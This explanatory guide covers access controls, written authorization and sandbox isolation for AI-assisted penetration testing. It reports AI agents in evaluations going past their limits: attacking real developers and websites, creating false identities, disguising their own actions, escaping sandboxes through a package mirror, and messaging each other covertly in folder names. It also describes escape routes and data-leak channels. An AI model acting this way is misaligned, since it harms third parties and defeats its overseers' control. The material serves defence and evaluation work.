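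Approval covers an organization, but only some of its people and programs should have the access. If it took effect everywhere, all 900 employees could receive reduced refusals, and the merchants' chatbot might too. A thief could then try 900 employee accounts instead of only the six testers' accounts. On most business products, both companies therefore leave the access off until an administrator assigns it to part of the account.

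Administrators assign the tier differently to people and to programs. For people who sign in to Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organizations, an owner attaches the tier to a custom role and gives that role to the right users. For programs that use the API, an administrator attaches the tier to a workspace. OpenAI also separates the two. A workspace owner enables Daybreak for roles in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an API organization owner enables it for individual projects. These two settings are independent, so turning one off leaves the other on.

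Neither company allows the access in the default workspace or project of an API account. One reason is that enabling a cyber tier there would give it to programs that have nothing to do with security. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, which covers sign-in for programs, every service account (an identity for a program rather than a person) automatically belongs to the organization's default workspace.

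OpenAI also separates the people who grant access from the people who use it. Only an owner of the whole API organization can enable Daybreak for a project, so a red team lead who owns the team's project could run it but not raise its tier. Codex adds a switch for each user, also off by default. With the switch off, a tester's requests get the standard safeguards, which suit everyday work that doesn't need looser ones.

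Some arrangements make it easy to give everyone access by mistake. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access turns on automatically for every user, with no way to limit it to a few of them. At OpenAI, an administrator could turn on Daybreak in the workspace default, which applies to everyone who doesn't have a different setting. OpenAI advises leaving the default off and creating an exception for the intended role.

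Anthropic's seat limits do little to prevent this kind of error in a small team. The payments company would use ten of its 75 Red Team seats, six for the testers and four for the account administrators, whom Anthropic also counts. It could fill the other 65 with people who don't need them. Anthropic forbids this by allowing a company to add only members of the team named in its application. However, the company gives the team's lead and approximate headcount in the application, not a full list, so it has to keep the list itself. A large company with 76 administrators would exceed the limit before adding any testers, and exceeding the limit suspends the access in every workspace.

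Once the settings are in place, the team should test them. OpenAI suggests asking the model for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web-development library, and running it only on a local machine. The test succeeds if the exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the patched one. A refusal does not prove that access is missing, because the tester may have used the wrong project or model, used an old key, or reached a limit that still applies. The company should also try the same request from the account of an employee outside the red team. If that account gets the exploit, the administrator may have given too many people access.

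### Keeping customers' requests out

Both companies grant access for a customer's internal work by default. Testing the payment application counts as internal even though merchants use it, because the company owns the code and its own staff direct the model. The merchants' chatbot does not count as internal. If its developers used an API key from the red team's project, merchants' questions would reach the model through a project meant for offensive testing, even though the provider has checked only the payments company.

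OpenAI handles the problem with a ban. Customers may not extend Daybreak to outside users or build it into a product, and the company refers those who want to do so to a separate partner program. Anthropic accepts applications for some external uses, but each service or product needs its own approval, and serving customers without it is grounds for removal from the program. Anthropic sorts these uses by how much control the customer has over the model:

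- In a managed service, the company's own staff operate the model for a customer, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The payments red team could test a merchant's checkout page, for instance, and send the merchant a report.
- In a constrained product, the company puts the model inside a tool of its own, and customers can neither give the model instructions nor read its unedited answers. A merchant might press a button that scans its checkout code and returns a fixed list of flaws.
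- An unconstrained product is any other customer-facing product. A chat window in which merchants write their own security questions would be one.

Anthropic accepts applications for managed services. In October it was not yet reviewing constrained or unconstrained products, but it has since opened applications for constrained products that use Defense Access. Unconstrained products remain unavailable. In a managed service, a vetted employee stands between the customer and the model, which keeps the customer from steering it. A constrained product has no such person, so its safety depends on a design that prevents customers from passing instructions to the model. For example, the scanner might follow comments in the merchant's code that were written as instructions.

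Outside testers also need their own approval. If the payments company hired a testing firm for January, it could not assign its own seats to the firm's staff. Anthropic tells such firms to submit their own applications, and a firm working for clients usually also needs approval as a managed service. OpenAI's terms likewise let a customer give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need.

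### What short-lived credentials buy

A stolen key gives the thief whatever access its project or workspace has. Anthropic's rule for Defense Access limits how long that access can last. A seven-day key stolen just after its creation works for 168 hours unless someone notices and revokes it. If the theft is equally likely at any point in the key's life, the thief has 84 hours on average. For a one-hour token, the maximum is one hour and the average is 30 minutes.

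How long a credential lasts matters because agents can do a lot in a week. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to gain control of AISI's simulated company network. At that pace, an agent could complete ten such runs in sequence before a seven-day key expired, but a one-hour token would expire long before the agent finished the first run.

From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys. Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access are inconsistent. The application requires the company to attest that it replaces keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps for Claude Console require administrators to turn keys off. The payments team should therefore plan to work without API keys.

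Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system that the company already runs:

1. The company's identity provider, such as its cloud platform, issues a signed token stating which program is asking.
2. The program sends that token to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the token's contents with rules that an administrator has set.
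4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for one service account.

The administrator can set the access token's lifetime *L* to between one minute and 24 hours. The default is one hour, though the guided setup suggests ten minutes. The token lasts for the smaller of *L* and 2*R*, where *R* is the time left on the identity token from step 1, but never less than a minute. For example, if the identity token has ten minutes left, an access token with the default one-hour setting lasts 20 minutes.

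OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange for its API and Codex, but the Daybreak instructions still tell API users to take a key from the enabled project. For GPT-6 Cyber, the list of approved network addresses gives such keys some protection.

Short-lived tokens help most when a thief has copied only the token, perhaps from a log file. A thief who controls the machine where the agent runs may be able to request new tokens for as long as the intrusion lasts. Anthropic warns that the method is only as strong as the company's identity provider. By default, the access token has the same permissions as a workspace API key, so a thief can do the same things with it, but for less time.

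The team could also switch to tokens but leave an old key in place. Anthropic's software checks for an API key before it tries federation, so a program with a forgotten key in its settings would keep using that key. Anthropic's migration steps are to remove the key everywhere, confirm that the program is using federation, and then delete the key from the account.

If all six testers share one key, the payments company can tell from the logs that the red team sent a request but not which tester sent it. It also has to replace the key for the other five when one tester leaves. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains that each program can instead have its own service account, with separate roles and its own audit trail. The company could give each tester's agent its own service account and have the testers sign in under their own names.

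The company also has a financial reason to keep track of its credentials. Under OpenAI's participant terms, the customer is responsible for everything done with those credentials and must report suspected unauthorized use immediately. If use that breaks the terms harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, and the liability limits in its main contract don't apply.

### Removing access when the work ends

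After January 22 the stated purpose no longer applies, but the seat limits and role settings don't remove the six testers automatically. Teams may want to leave the access on because winning approval again could take weeks. They can avoid that delay by keeping the company's approval and removing only the individual grants. At Anthropic, an administrator can add the testers back without a new application. At OpenAI, role and project settings are separate, so an administrator has to change both. OpenAI says role changes take about ten minutes and API project changes about fifteen. The payments company can therefore switch the access off on January 22 and restore it on the morning of the next test.

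## Writing down what the AI tool is authorized to test

By January 11 the payments company's six testers will have an approved account and a model that writes exploits, but the provider's approval gives them no right to use the model on any system. The company therefore needs its own written authorization, and the agent needs instructions that leave as little of that authorization as possible to interpretation.

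### Who can give permission

Permission has to come from someone entitled to control access to the system. For the staging copy, that might be the chief technology officer, who is responsible for the payment platform. The red team's lead should not be the only person to sign, because the testers would then be setting their own limits.

If the staging copy runs on rented cloud servers, the company controls the software on them, but the cloud host owns the machines and management services and sets its own conditions for testing. Amazon Web Services, for example, has let customers test their own resources on a published list of services without asking first, but it bars flooding attacks. The team should read the host's current policy before anyone signs.

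A supplier such as the fraud-checking firm has to consent separately, because a contract to use a service gives no right to attack it.

Testing can also disrupt systems shared within the company. Suppose the staging copy uses the same employee login service as the live application. The company owns that service, so it needs no outside consent, but a test that locked accounts would also keep staff out of live systems. Either the manager who runs the login service has to agree to the test, or the authorization has to exclude the service.

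### Unauthorized access in American and British law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer". That term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every machine on the internet. A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. Other parts of the Act cover damage to computers and allow some victims to sue.

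In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowly read the phrase "exceeds authorized access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because the phrase covers people who enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. An authorization should therefore specify which parts of a system the testers may enter, as well as the purpose of the test.

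In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The policy gives testers some reassurance, but it does not replace the owner's permission or prevent a private lawsuit.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data that they know is unauthorized, even if the attempt fails. Under section 17, access is unauthorized when the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and has no consent from anyone who is. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts by a person who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless as to whether the act will do so. It also covers a person who causes such an act to be done, which could matter when a tester starts an agent.

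Legislators wrote both statutes long before testers could give an agent a target and let it choose the method. Because the offences depend on the person's state of mind, a tester whose agent attacked a stranger's server without the tester's knowledge might lack the necessary intent. It is less clear how a court would treat a tester who gave an agent vague limits and open internet access, particularly where recklessness is enough for an offence. A signed authorization is evidence of the owner's consent and of how the testers understood their limits.

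### Rules of engagement

Testers put these limits into rules of engagement, a document that sets a security test's scope, limits, contacts and stop conditions. NIST, the American standards agency, includes a template in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008). Under the guide, the rules authorize a test team to carry out defined activities without asking permission each time. NIST also recommends involving legal advisers in every penetration test. The template predates AI agents, but the payments team can adapt it.

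The team can copy the purpose from its access record. If the purpose is to find flaws in the staging copy, for example, breaking into an engineer's laptop doesn't serve it.

The NIST template then calls for the addresses or other identifiers of the systems the team may test, and an "exclude list" of systems it may not. Someone who knows the network should verify every address, because names can be misleading. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The environment should have been offline, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited the real website, mistaking it for part of the simulation.

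Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and traced Claude's three break-ins to Irregular's exercises as well. Those exercises also used fictional scenarios. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the instructions wrongly stated that the agents had no internet access and did not limit where they could search for the hidden information.

The team should next list the techniques it allows, such as attempts to bypass the login page, and those it forbids, such as flooding a server or deleting data. A general phrase such as "standard penetration-testing methods" is too loose, because some standard methods involve deceiving people.

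The time window needs dates, hours and a time zone. An agent can keep working overnight or leave a scheduled task behind, so the team should also forbid it to leave anything running outside those hours.

Data handling covers what the testers may collect, where they keep it and when they delete it. The results need particular care because they describe flaws that an attacker could use. With a hosted model, the provider also receives whatever the agent sends, so the company has to decide whether the test may include real customer records.

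The contacts should include the owner of each target and the staff who watch the network. When AISI used agents to probe its own cloud systems for misconfigurations, its monitoring flagged unexpected traffic from the staging environment and repeated attempts to assume credentials. Staff who didn't know about such a test could spend hours investigating it, and staff who knew about it but not its details could dismiss a real attack as part of it.

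Under the NIST template, the team also agrees in advance when to halt and what to do if a test damages the network or a real attacker appears. For the payments test, reasonable stop conditions would include a target going down, real customer data turning up, and any contact with an address not on the list.

### AISI's July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026, AISI gave its agents named targets and exclusions, but some of them still attacked third parties. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for testing. AISI told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, break into three connected networks and retrieve a flag. It identified those networks as in scope and several other systems as out of scope.

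AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant that no agent had to escape its sandbox to get online. It had also disabled the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it gave them no explicit rule about how they could use the internet.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not all separate failures.

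That run lasted more than 30 hours, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. Mythos 5 could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub for words connected with the fictional setting. It found one developer whose project had a matching keyword, then another whose email address shared a term with the simulation's network records. It wrongly concluded from these coincidences that both developers were part of the exercise.

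The agent then proposed a malicious change to one developer's project. It created false identities to vouch for the change and sent the developers messages intended to get harmful code running. After someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer refused the code. An outsider who suspected it was malicious ran it in an isolated container, and the agent briefly gained access to the container. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

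An exposed access token spread the problem to other runs. Chaos Labs reports that one Mythos 5 agent created 145 code repositories on GitHub and left the token publicly visible. Agents in other runs found it and took over the account. GPT-5.6 Sol used it too, and registered accounts with outside network providers. It then connected a server in its test environment to the public internet so that outsiders could reach it. The server contained exploit code for the range. The setup did not work. According to OpenAI, AISI classed Sol's actions as unsanctioned because they involved real outside services and were unnecessary for the task.

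Errors in the written scope contributed to this behavior. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within scope. According to Chaos Labs, the prompt listed the intended entry point as out of scope. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behavior in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

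AISI acknowledged in its technical report that clearer instructions might have prevented the behavior. It had not realized they were necessary, partly because the developers had trained these models to follow written principles of conduct. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Inside AI Policy that the agents had clearly gone beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions" (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

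### What a human tester would infer

Most human testers hired to break into three named networks would understand that the job does not include deceiving an unrelated programmer, but an agent may not. A longer list of exclusions won't solve the problem. The task summary that Mythos 5 was working from when it attacked, which AISI later published, excluded the agent's own part of the network, a support network and a logging server marked "DO NOT TOUCH". All three were part of the test setup, and nobody would have thought to add unrelated programmers on GitHub.

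Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, followed up the incident for AISI and catalogued the model's bad arguments for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 argued in 34% of its answers that the exercise had to be solvable, and noted in 26% that other routes looked blocked. In a few answers, it counted the maintainer's absence from the exclusion list as evidence. A safer rule is to forbid everything outside the target list, whether or not it is on the exclusion list.

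An agent also needs explicit answers to five questions that a human tester might settle by common sense.

| Question | What happened in AISI's evaluation | Rule to write down |
|---|---|---|
| May it use the internet? | Agents used access meant for downloading tools to reach strangers | Name the permitted sites and purposes; permission to read or download does not include posting or uploading |
| May it create accounts? | Mythos 5 created false identities, and GPT-5.6 Sol registered with outside providers | Use only the test accounts supplied |
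| May it use credentials it finds? | Agents took over an account with a token that another agent had exposed | Report them, and don't try them without written approval |
| May it contact people? | Mythos 5 sent messages to developers and pressed them to accept its code | Contact only the people named in the rules |
| May it act on systems it discovers? | A shared keyword led Mythos 5 to an unrelated project | Record the system and leave it alone until the signatory adds it |

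Even a careful document will miss some cases, so it also has to specify what the agent does when the rules don't cover a system. The agent should leave that system alone, record the question and ask a named person, then continue only with work that the rules clearly allow. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models in simulated tests sometimes treated a routine message to continue the task as authorization to attack. The rules should therefore state that a general instruction to continue, an automated reply or the lack of a reply does not count as permission.

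The agent also needs permission to fail. AISI's prompt encouraged agents to keep trying different methods if their first approach failed, which is good advice only when a legitimate route exists. *AI Safety* quotes what one OpenAI agent wrote before the Hugging Face attack: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However, task impossible." That agent had recognized the limit but put the task first. The payments team should tell its agent that "I could not do this within the rules" is an acceptable result.

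### What better wording can and cannot prevent

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much it would have helped to give the agent clearer information. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their earlier history with a summary, and Mythos 5's summaries had described real people as "personas". The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change and corrected the misleading terms. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developers were real and outside the authorized targets, and let the model continue in a simulation.

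The clarifications did not change what Mythos 5 did. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 attempts. Once it had about four clarifications, it usually answered correctly, when asked separately, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued while giving the correct answer about harm. Asking an agent about its scope before a test is therefore a poor way to check whether it will stay within that scope.

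A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section that prohibited attacking the developers and called for earlier actions to be undone, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The experiment tested the prohibition's wording under difficult conditions. The agent had already begun an attack, the summary still listed further steps toward it, and the prohibition appeared in the summary rather than in the main instructions. A rule given at the start may work better, as GPT-6 Astra's attacks fell sharply under clearer instructions. The payments team should also supply the full authorization again, unchanged, whenever the agent summarizes its work, so that a mistaken summary can't replace it.

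Agents can break even a rule stated in their prompt when following it means failing the task. *ROGUE-AI*, a project described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), rebuilt part of the OpenAI incident offline. Some agents could not finish because another agent had the decryption key they needed. The prompt included a rule against messaging other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted messages. Stopping an agent that understands a rule but breaks it requires technical limits.

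### The payments team's authorization

The one-page authorization below and the company in it are fictional, and the IP addresses come from a block reserved for examples. A real authorization would include names, telephone numbers and actual IP addresses.

| Item | Authorization |
|---|---|
| Permission | I am responsible for the payment platform. I authorize the six testers on the attached list, and the agent they operate, to test the targets below. Signed by the chief technology officer, January 8, 2027. |
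| Purpose | Find exploitable flaws in the staging copy of the payment application and report confirmed flaws to the payments engineers. |
| Targets | Web server 192.0.2.20, application server 192.0.2.21 and database server 192.0.2.22. The platform engineer verified these addresses on January 7. Everything else is out of scope, even if this document does not mention it. |
| Exclusions | The live payment application, the employee login service, the cloud host's management services and all suppliers' systems. |
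| Permitted techniques | On the targets only: scanning, attempts to bypass login, malicious input, exploits, and attempts to gain further rights. |
| Forbidden techniques | Flooding, deleting or encrypting data, deceiving people, self-spreading code, and changes that survive a restart. |
| Time | January 11–22, 2027, Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 18:00 New York time. Leave nothing running outside these hours. |
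| Data | Use invented customer records. Store results only in the red team's encrypted folder and delete working copies by February 22. |
| Internet and accounts | Do not use the internet. The testers will supply tools and four test accounts. Do not create others. |
| Found credentials | Report them to the red team lead. Do not use them without the lead's written approval, and never outside the targets. |
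| People | The agent may contact only the red team lead. The lead will contact the system owners and the network monitoring team. |
| Unclear cases | If these rules do not clearly permit an action, do not take it. Record the question, ask the red team lead and continue only with permitted work. An automated reply, a general instruction to continue or no reply is not permission. Only the chief technology officer may add a target. |
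| Stop conditions | Stop all work and alert the red team lead if the agent contacts an unlisted system, real customer data appears, a target stops responding or a real attack begins. |
| Incomplete work | Reporting that a task is impossible within these rules is an acceptable result. |

Before anyone signs, the team can try the draft on awkward cases. *ScopeBench* (2026), a set of 30 pilot tasks for testing whether agents respect written limits, has a useful method for this. For each task, it lists the forbidden systems, identities and operations, and matches every prohibition to a clause that the agent can read. If the payments team wants to forbid something but can't find a clause that does so, the draft has a gap.

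Suppose the agent reads a configuration file on the application server and finds the address of the fraud-checking firm's live service, together with an access key. Under the draft, the agent may not attack the firm's server, because the authorization excludes suppliers' systems, and it may not use the key there even with the red team lead's approval.

A test transaction is a harder case. The draft allows malicious input to the staging web server, so the agent might put an attack string in the merchant name field. The application would then forward that field to the fraud-checking firm. The agent would have contacted only a listed target, but its attack string would have reached a system the company has no right to test. If the agent had already read the configuration file, the rule for unclear cases should make it stop and ask. But if it sent the transaction on the first morning, before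 it knew about the connection, it would have no reason to ask.

The team therefore has to find such connections before the test. It can ask the payments engineers for a list of every outside service that the three servers call, and decide how to handle each one. The fraud-checking firm might agree in writing to specified tests, but that could take weeks. The team could forbid all transactions, but it would miss much of what the payment application does. For a ten-day test, the simplest solution is to replace the firm's service with a local stand-in that returns prepared answers, though this will not reveal flaws in the live connection.

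The team could add this to the list of targets: "Do not submit transactions until the red team lead confirms in writing that the payments engineers have replaced the fraud-checking service with a local stand-in and checked that the three servers call no other outside service." If the engineers haven't finished by January 11, the agent can start with the login page.

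## Isolating the environment in which the tool runs

The payments team's authorization forbids the agent from using the internet, but an agent can misread or break a rule. Isolation limits the consequences. If the sandbox has no route to the fraud-checking firm's live server, an agent that tries to attack that server gets a connection error.

Complete isolation is hard to maintain because the people working inside need things from outside. *An Isolated Network for Research* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1996) describes researchers who needed an isolated network to study attack tools safely but also had to bring in data from the internet. An AI agent likewise needs software and a connection to its model, and either can become a way out.

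### Building the sandbox

The agent's commands should run in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the team starts from a clean copy and deletes after each run. Many AI tools use containers instead. Containers separate programs from one another but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so an agent that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine.

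Deleting the virtual machine removes files and programs that one run might leave for the next. The team also has to clear any storage shared between runs. In OpenAI's case, agents in a later run found key material and code in a shared cache and used them to regain administrator access.

Stronger isolation can slow the work or break tools. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes its sandboxes in *Isolation Levels*. In the most restricted virtual machines, a loop that started programs one after another could start about 35 a second, compared with about 410 in a less restricted version. The difference disappeared when many loops ran at once. Older 32-bit programs generally don't run in METR's virtual machines, and in one type a debugger can attach only to programs it started itself. Red teams are likely to notice such limits because their tools often rely on low-level functions.

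The virtual machine and the three staging servers should share a separate network with no route to the office, the live application or the cloud host's management services. This prevents an agent that takes over a staging server from using it to reach other company systems. The team should also block the cloud host's metadata service, from which a rented machine can fetch temporary credentials. However, an isolated test will miss flaws that real attackers could use in the connections between systems, such as the connection between the payment application and the employee login service.

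The staging copy should hold invented customers and test card numbers, so that an agent that copies the whole database exposes nobody's details. Engineers who build the copy from the live system also have to replace its passwords, keys and outside addresses, because a live key still works from a copy. Invented records tend to be tidier than real ones, so a test may miss flaws that appear only with ten-year-old accounts or unusual names. The team can reduce this problem by making some records deliberately awkward.

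Egress control limits which outside network addresses a system may contact. The safest approach is to block everything by default and keep a short allowlist of exceptions. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a design in which a new sandbox can reach only its own components and an internal name service. Staff allow websites by exact name, so permission for example.com doesn't extend to api.example.com. A proxy, a program that relays web requests, enforces the allowlist from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it. For most allowed sites, the proxy accepts requests to read a page but refuses uploads.

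An allowlist can't stop an agent from sending information to a site on the list. Even a request to read a page can carry data in the web address. Proxies can also distort a test. In one of METR's configurations, a port scan, which checks what services a machine offers, shows every port as open. The payments team needs no websites on its list because the testers supply the tools. Without them, though, its agent can't look up documentation or recent vulnerability reports as a real attacker would.

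A hosted model complicates isolation because the agent's messages have to reach the provider. At METR, the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs neither the provider's address nor its key. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a setup in which software inside the environment connects to OpenAI, and the customer has to add the necessary addresses to the allowlist. Either way, the team should turn off web search and other tools that run on the provider's servers. The sandbox's network rules don't apply to them, so METR advises treating them as network access.

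Agents often install software packages. An internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages, lets them do this without contacting a public registry. Many mirrors download missing packages from the internet on request, so they have the outside connection that the sandbox lacks. For a ten-day test, the payments team can load approved packages onto a mirror that has no internet connection and accepts no uploads. The agent will sometimes have to wait while a tester checks and adds a package.

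Name resolution, which turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address, needs its own limits. A lookup normally travels to a server chosen by the name's owner, so an agent could put data in the name and send it out without opening a web page. E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, warns that allowing a public name server leaves a gap and recommends using one the customer runs. The payments team's server should answer only for the staging systems and forward no lookups. Testers often confirm a flaw by making the target contact an outside address. That won't work here, but they can run a listener inside the isolated network instead.

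### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on the ExploitGym exercises. It had reduced both models' refusals and switched off its production classifiers to measure what the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through JFrog's Artifactory, a mirror that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

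On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then exploited weaknesses in Artifactory and sent its requests through the mirror instead.

OpenAI had tried to close this route days before. In late June agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory, and their activity took it out of service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a credential that many runs had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, JFrog later credited OpenAI's models with finding nine previously unknown vulnerabilities in self-hosted versions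 of the software. Fixing the flaws OpenAI already knew about could not have made the mirror safe.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers to their exercises. They found credentials belonging to the site's users exposed online and used them, together with flaws in its systems, to run their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. In under 13 hours they went from running code in a single container to having administrative access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

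Agents tried harder to get around the isolation when tasks were difficult. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in Artifactory. After the rebuild, the agents wrote their messages in folder names. A mirror that lets agents create even an empty folder therefore gives them a way to communicate.

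A customer's agent would normally run under more restraint than the one in OpenAI's research setup. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it supplies with Codex could cut attacks on surrounding infrastructure to less than 1% of the rate in that setup. The payments team would benefit from those protections, but that figure is a best case from OpenAI's own tests, and the team will be using a model that refuses less often.

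OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the affected environment and redesigned its isolation on the assumption that any one part may fail. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of servers. The payments company can do the same on a small scale by blocking outside traffic both in the virtual machine's network settings and at a separate firewall. Ideally, different people would manage the two, so that one person's mistake doesn't open both.

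### Test networks that were open from the start

Anthropic's models did not have to break through any barrier, because the test machines were already online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the three break-ins to six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, and neither it nor Irregular knew that the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In September it disclosed a fourth incident from another Irregular exercise, which brought the total to seven runs.

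Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company whose name matched a real website's domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found the real company online, broke in, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, Python's public package registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model, unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application.

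OpenAI's test with Irregular, in which a fictional target also shared its name with a real domain, went wrong in much the same way. The model broke into the real website through a basic flaw, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Both the matching name and the open network were necessary for this to happen, since the name would not have led to the real site on a closed network. The payments team can avoid the naming mistake by giving its staging servers names that end in ".test", which the internet's standards body has reserved so that nobody can register them. A safe name would not have been enough in Anthropic's case, because the research model searched for other targets once it was online.

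A Meta model also reached the internet and compromised an outside organization during testing with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular correctly stressed that the incidents did not involve a sandbox escape, but this offers limited reassurance because its exercises had no boundary to escape. Claude broke into its targets with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, whereas OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown vulnerabilities to get past a real boundary.

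The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. A team can make a breach less likely by running fewer shared services and adding independent layers, but those layers don't help if nobody has switched them on, so someone also has to check that the boundary exists. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating every internet path before the evaluations began could have prevented its incidents. AISI's July evaluation was neither kind of failure, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

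Checking the settings is not enough, because some products start without the protection that their users expect. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, part of the documentation for its software-development platform, explains that if the sandbox can't start, the agent runs without it after a warning, unless the customer has marked the sandbox as required. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug, since fixed, in which the software did not properly enforce its network limits under the strictest setting, where the user had allowed no sites. An agent that looked offline from its configuration could therefore have had network access.

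### What the models did when a target looked real

An agent may continue even when the boundary is missing. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but continued anyway. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the company was reachable from the test network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

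Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because its systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic replayed this run too, with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

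The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later noticed that a server it had compromised was unrelated to the exercise, and it stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models claimed to believe and that their reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer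 models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on a real network.

Going by these results, an agent is a poor judge of whether its own sandbox works. Telling the models that they had no internet access also gave them a reason to treat real websites as simulated, so the payments team could change its instructions to say: "Treat every system you can reach as real. If you can reach anything outside the target list, the isolation has failed. Stop and tell the red team lead."

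### Testing the boundary before the agent starts

OpenAI advises Daybreak users to test their sandbox boundaries regularly. At the payments company, the platform engineer could do this on January 8, the Friday before the test. The engineer needs a small server on the public internet and a domain name, both owned by the company, so that logs outside the sandbox will record anything that gets out. The engineer should also try the same connections from an ordinary office computer. If they fail there too, the outside server may be down, and a failed connection from inside the sandbox would not show that the sandbox blocked it.

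| What the engineer tries from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect to the three staging servers | All three respond |
| Connect to the company's outside server by name and by numeric address, on several ports | Every attempt fails, the firewall records it, and the outside server's log stays empty |
| Connect to the live application and the employee login service, with their owners' agreement | No connection |
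| Look up a staging server's name | The correct staging address |
| Look up the live application's name and an invented name under the company's outside domain | No answer, and the domain's name server records no query |
| Send a lookup directly to a public name server | No answer |
| Download an approved package from the mirror | The download succeeds |
| Request a public package that is not on the approved list | The mirror reports that it doesn't have the package and makes no outside connection |
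| Upload a file or create a folder on the mirror | The mirror refuses |
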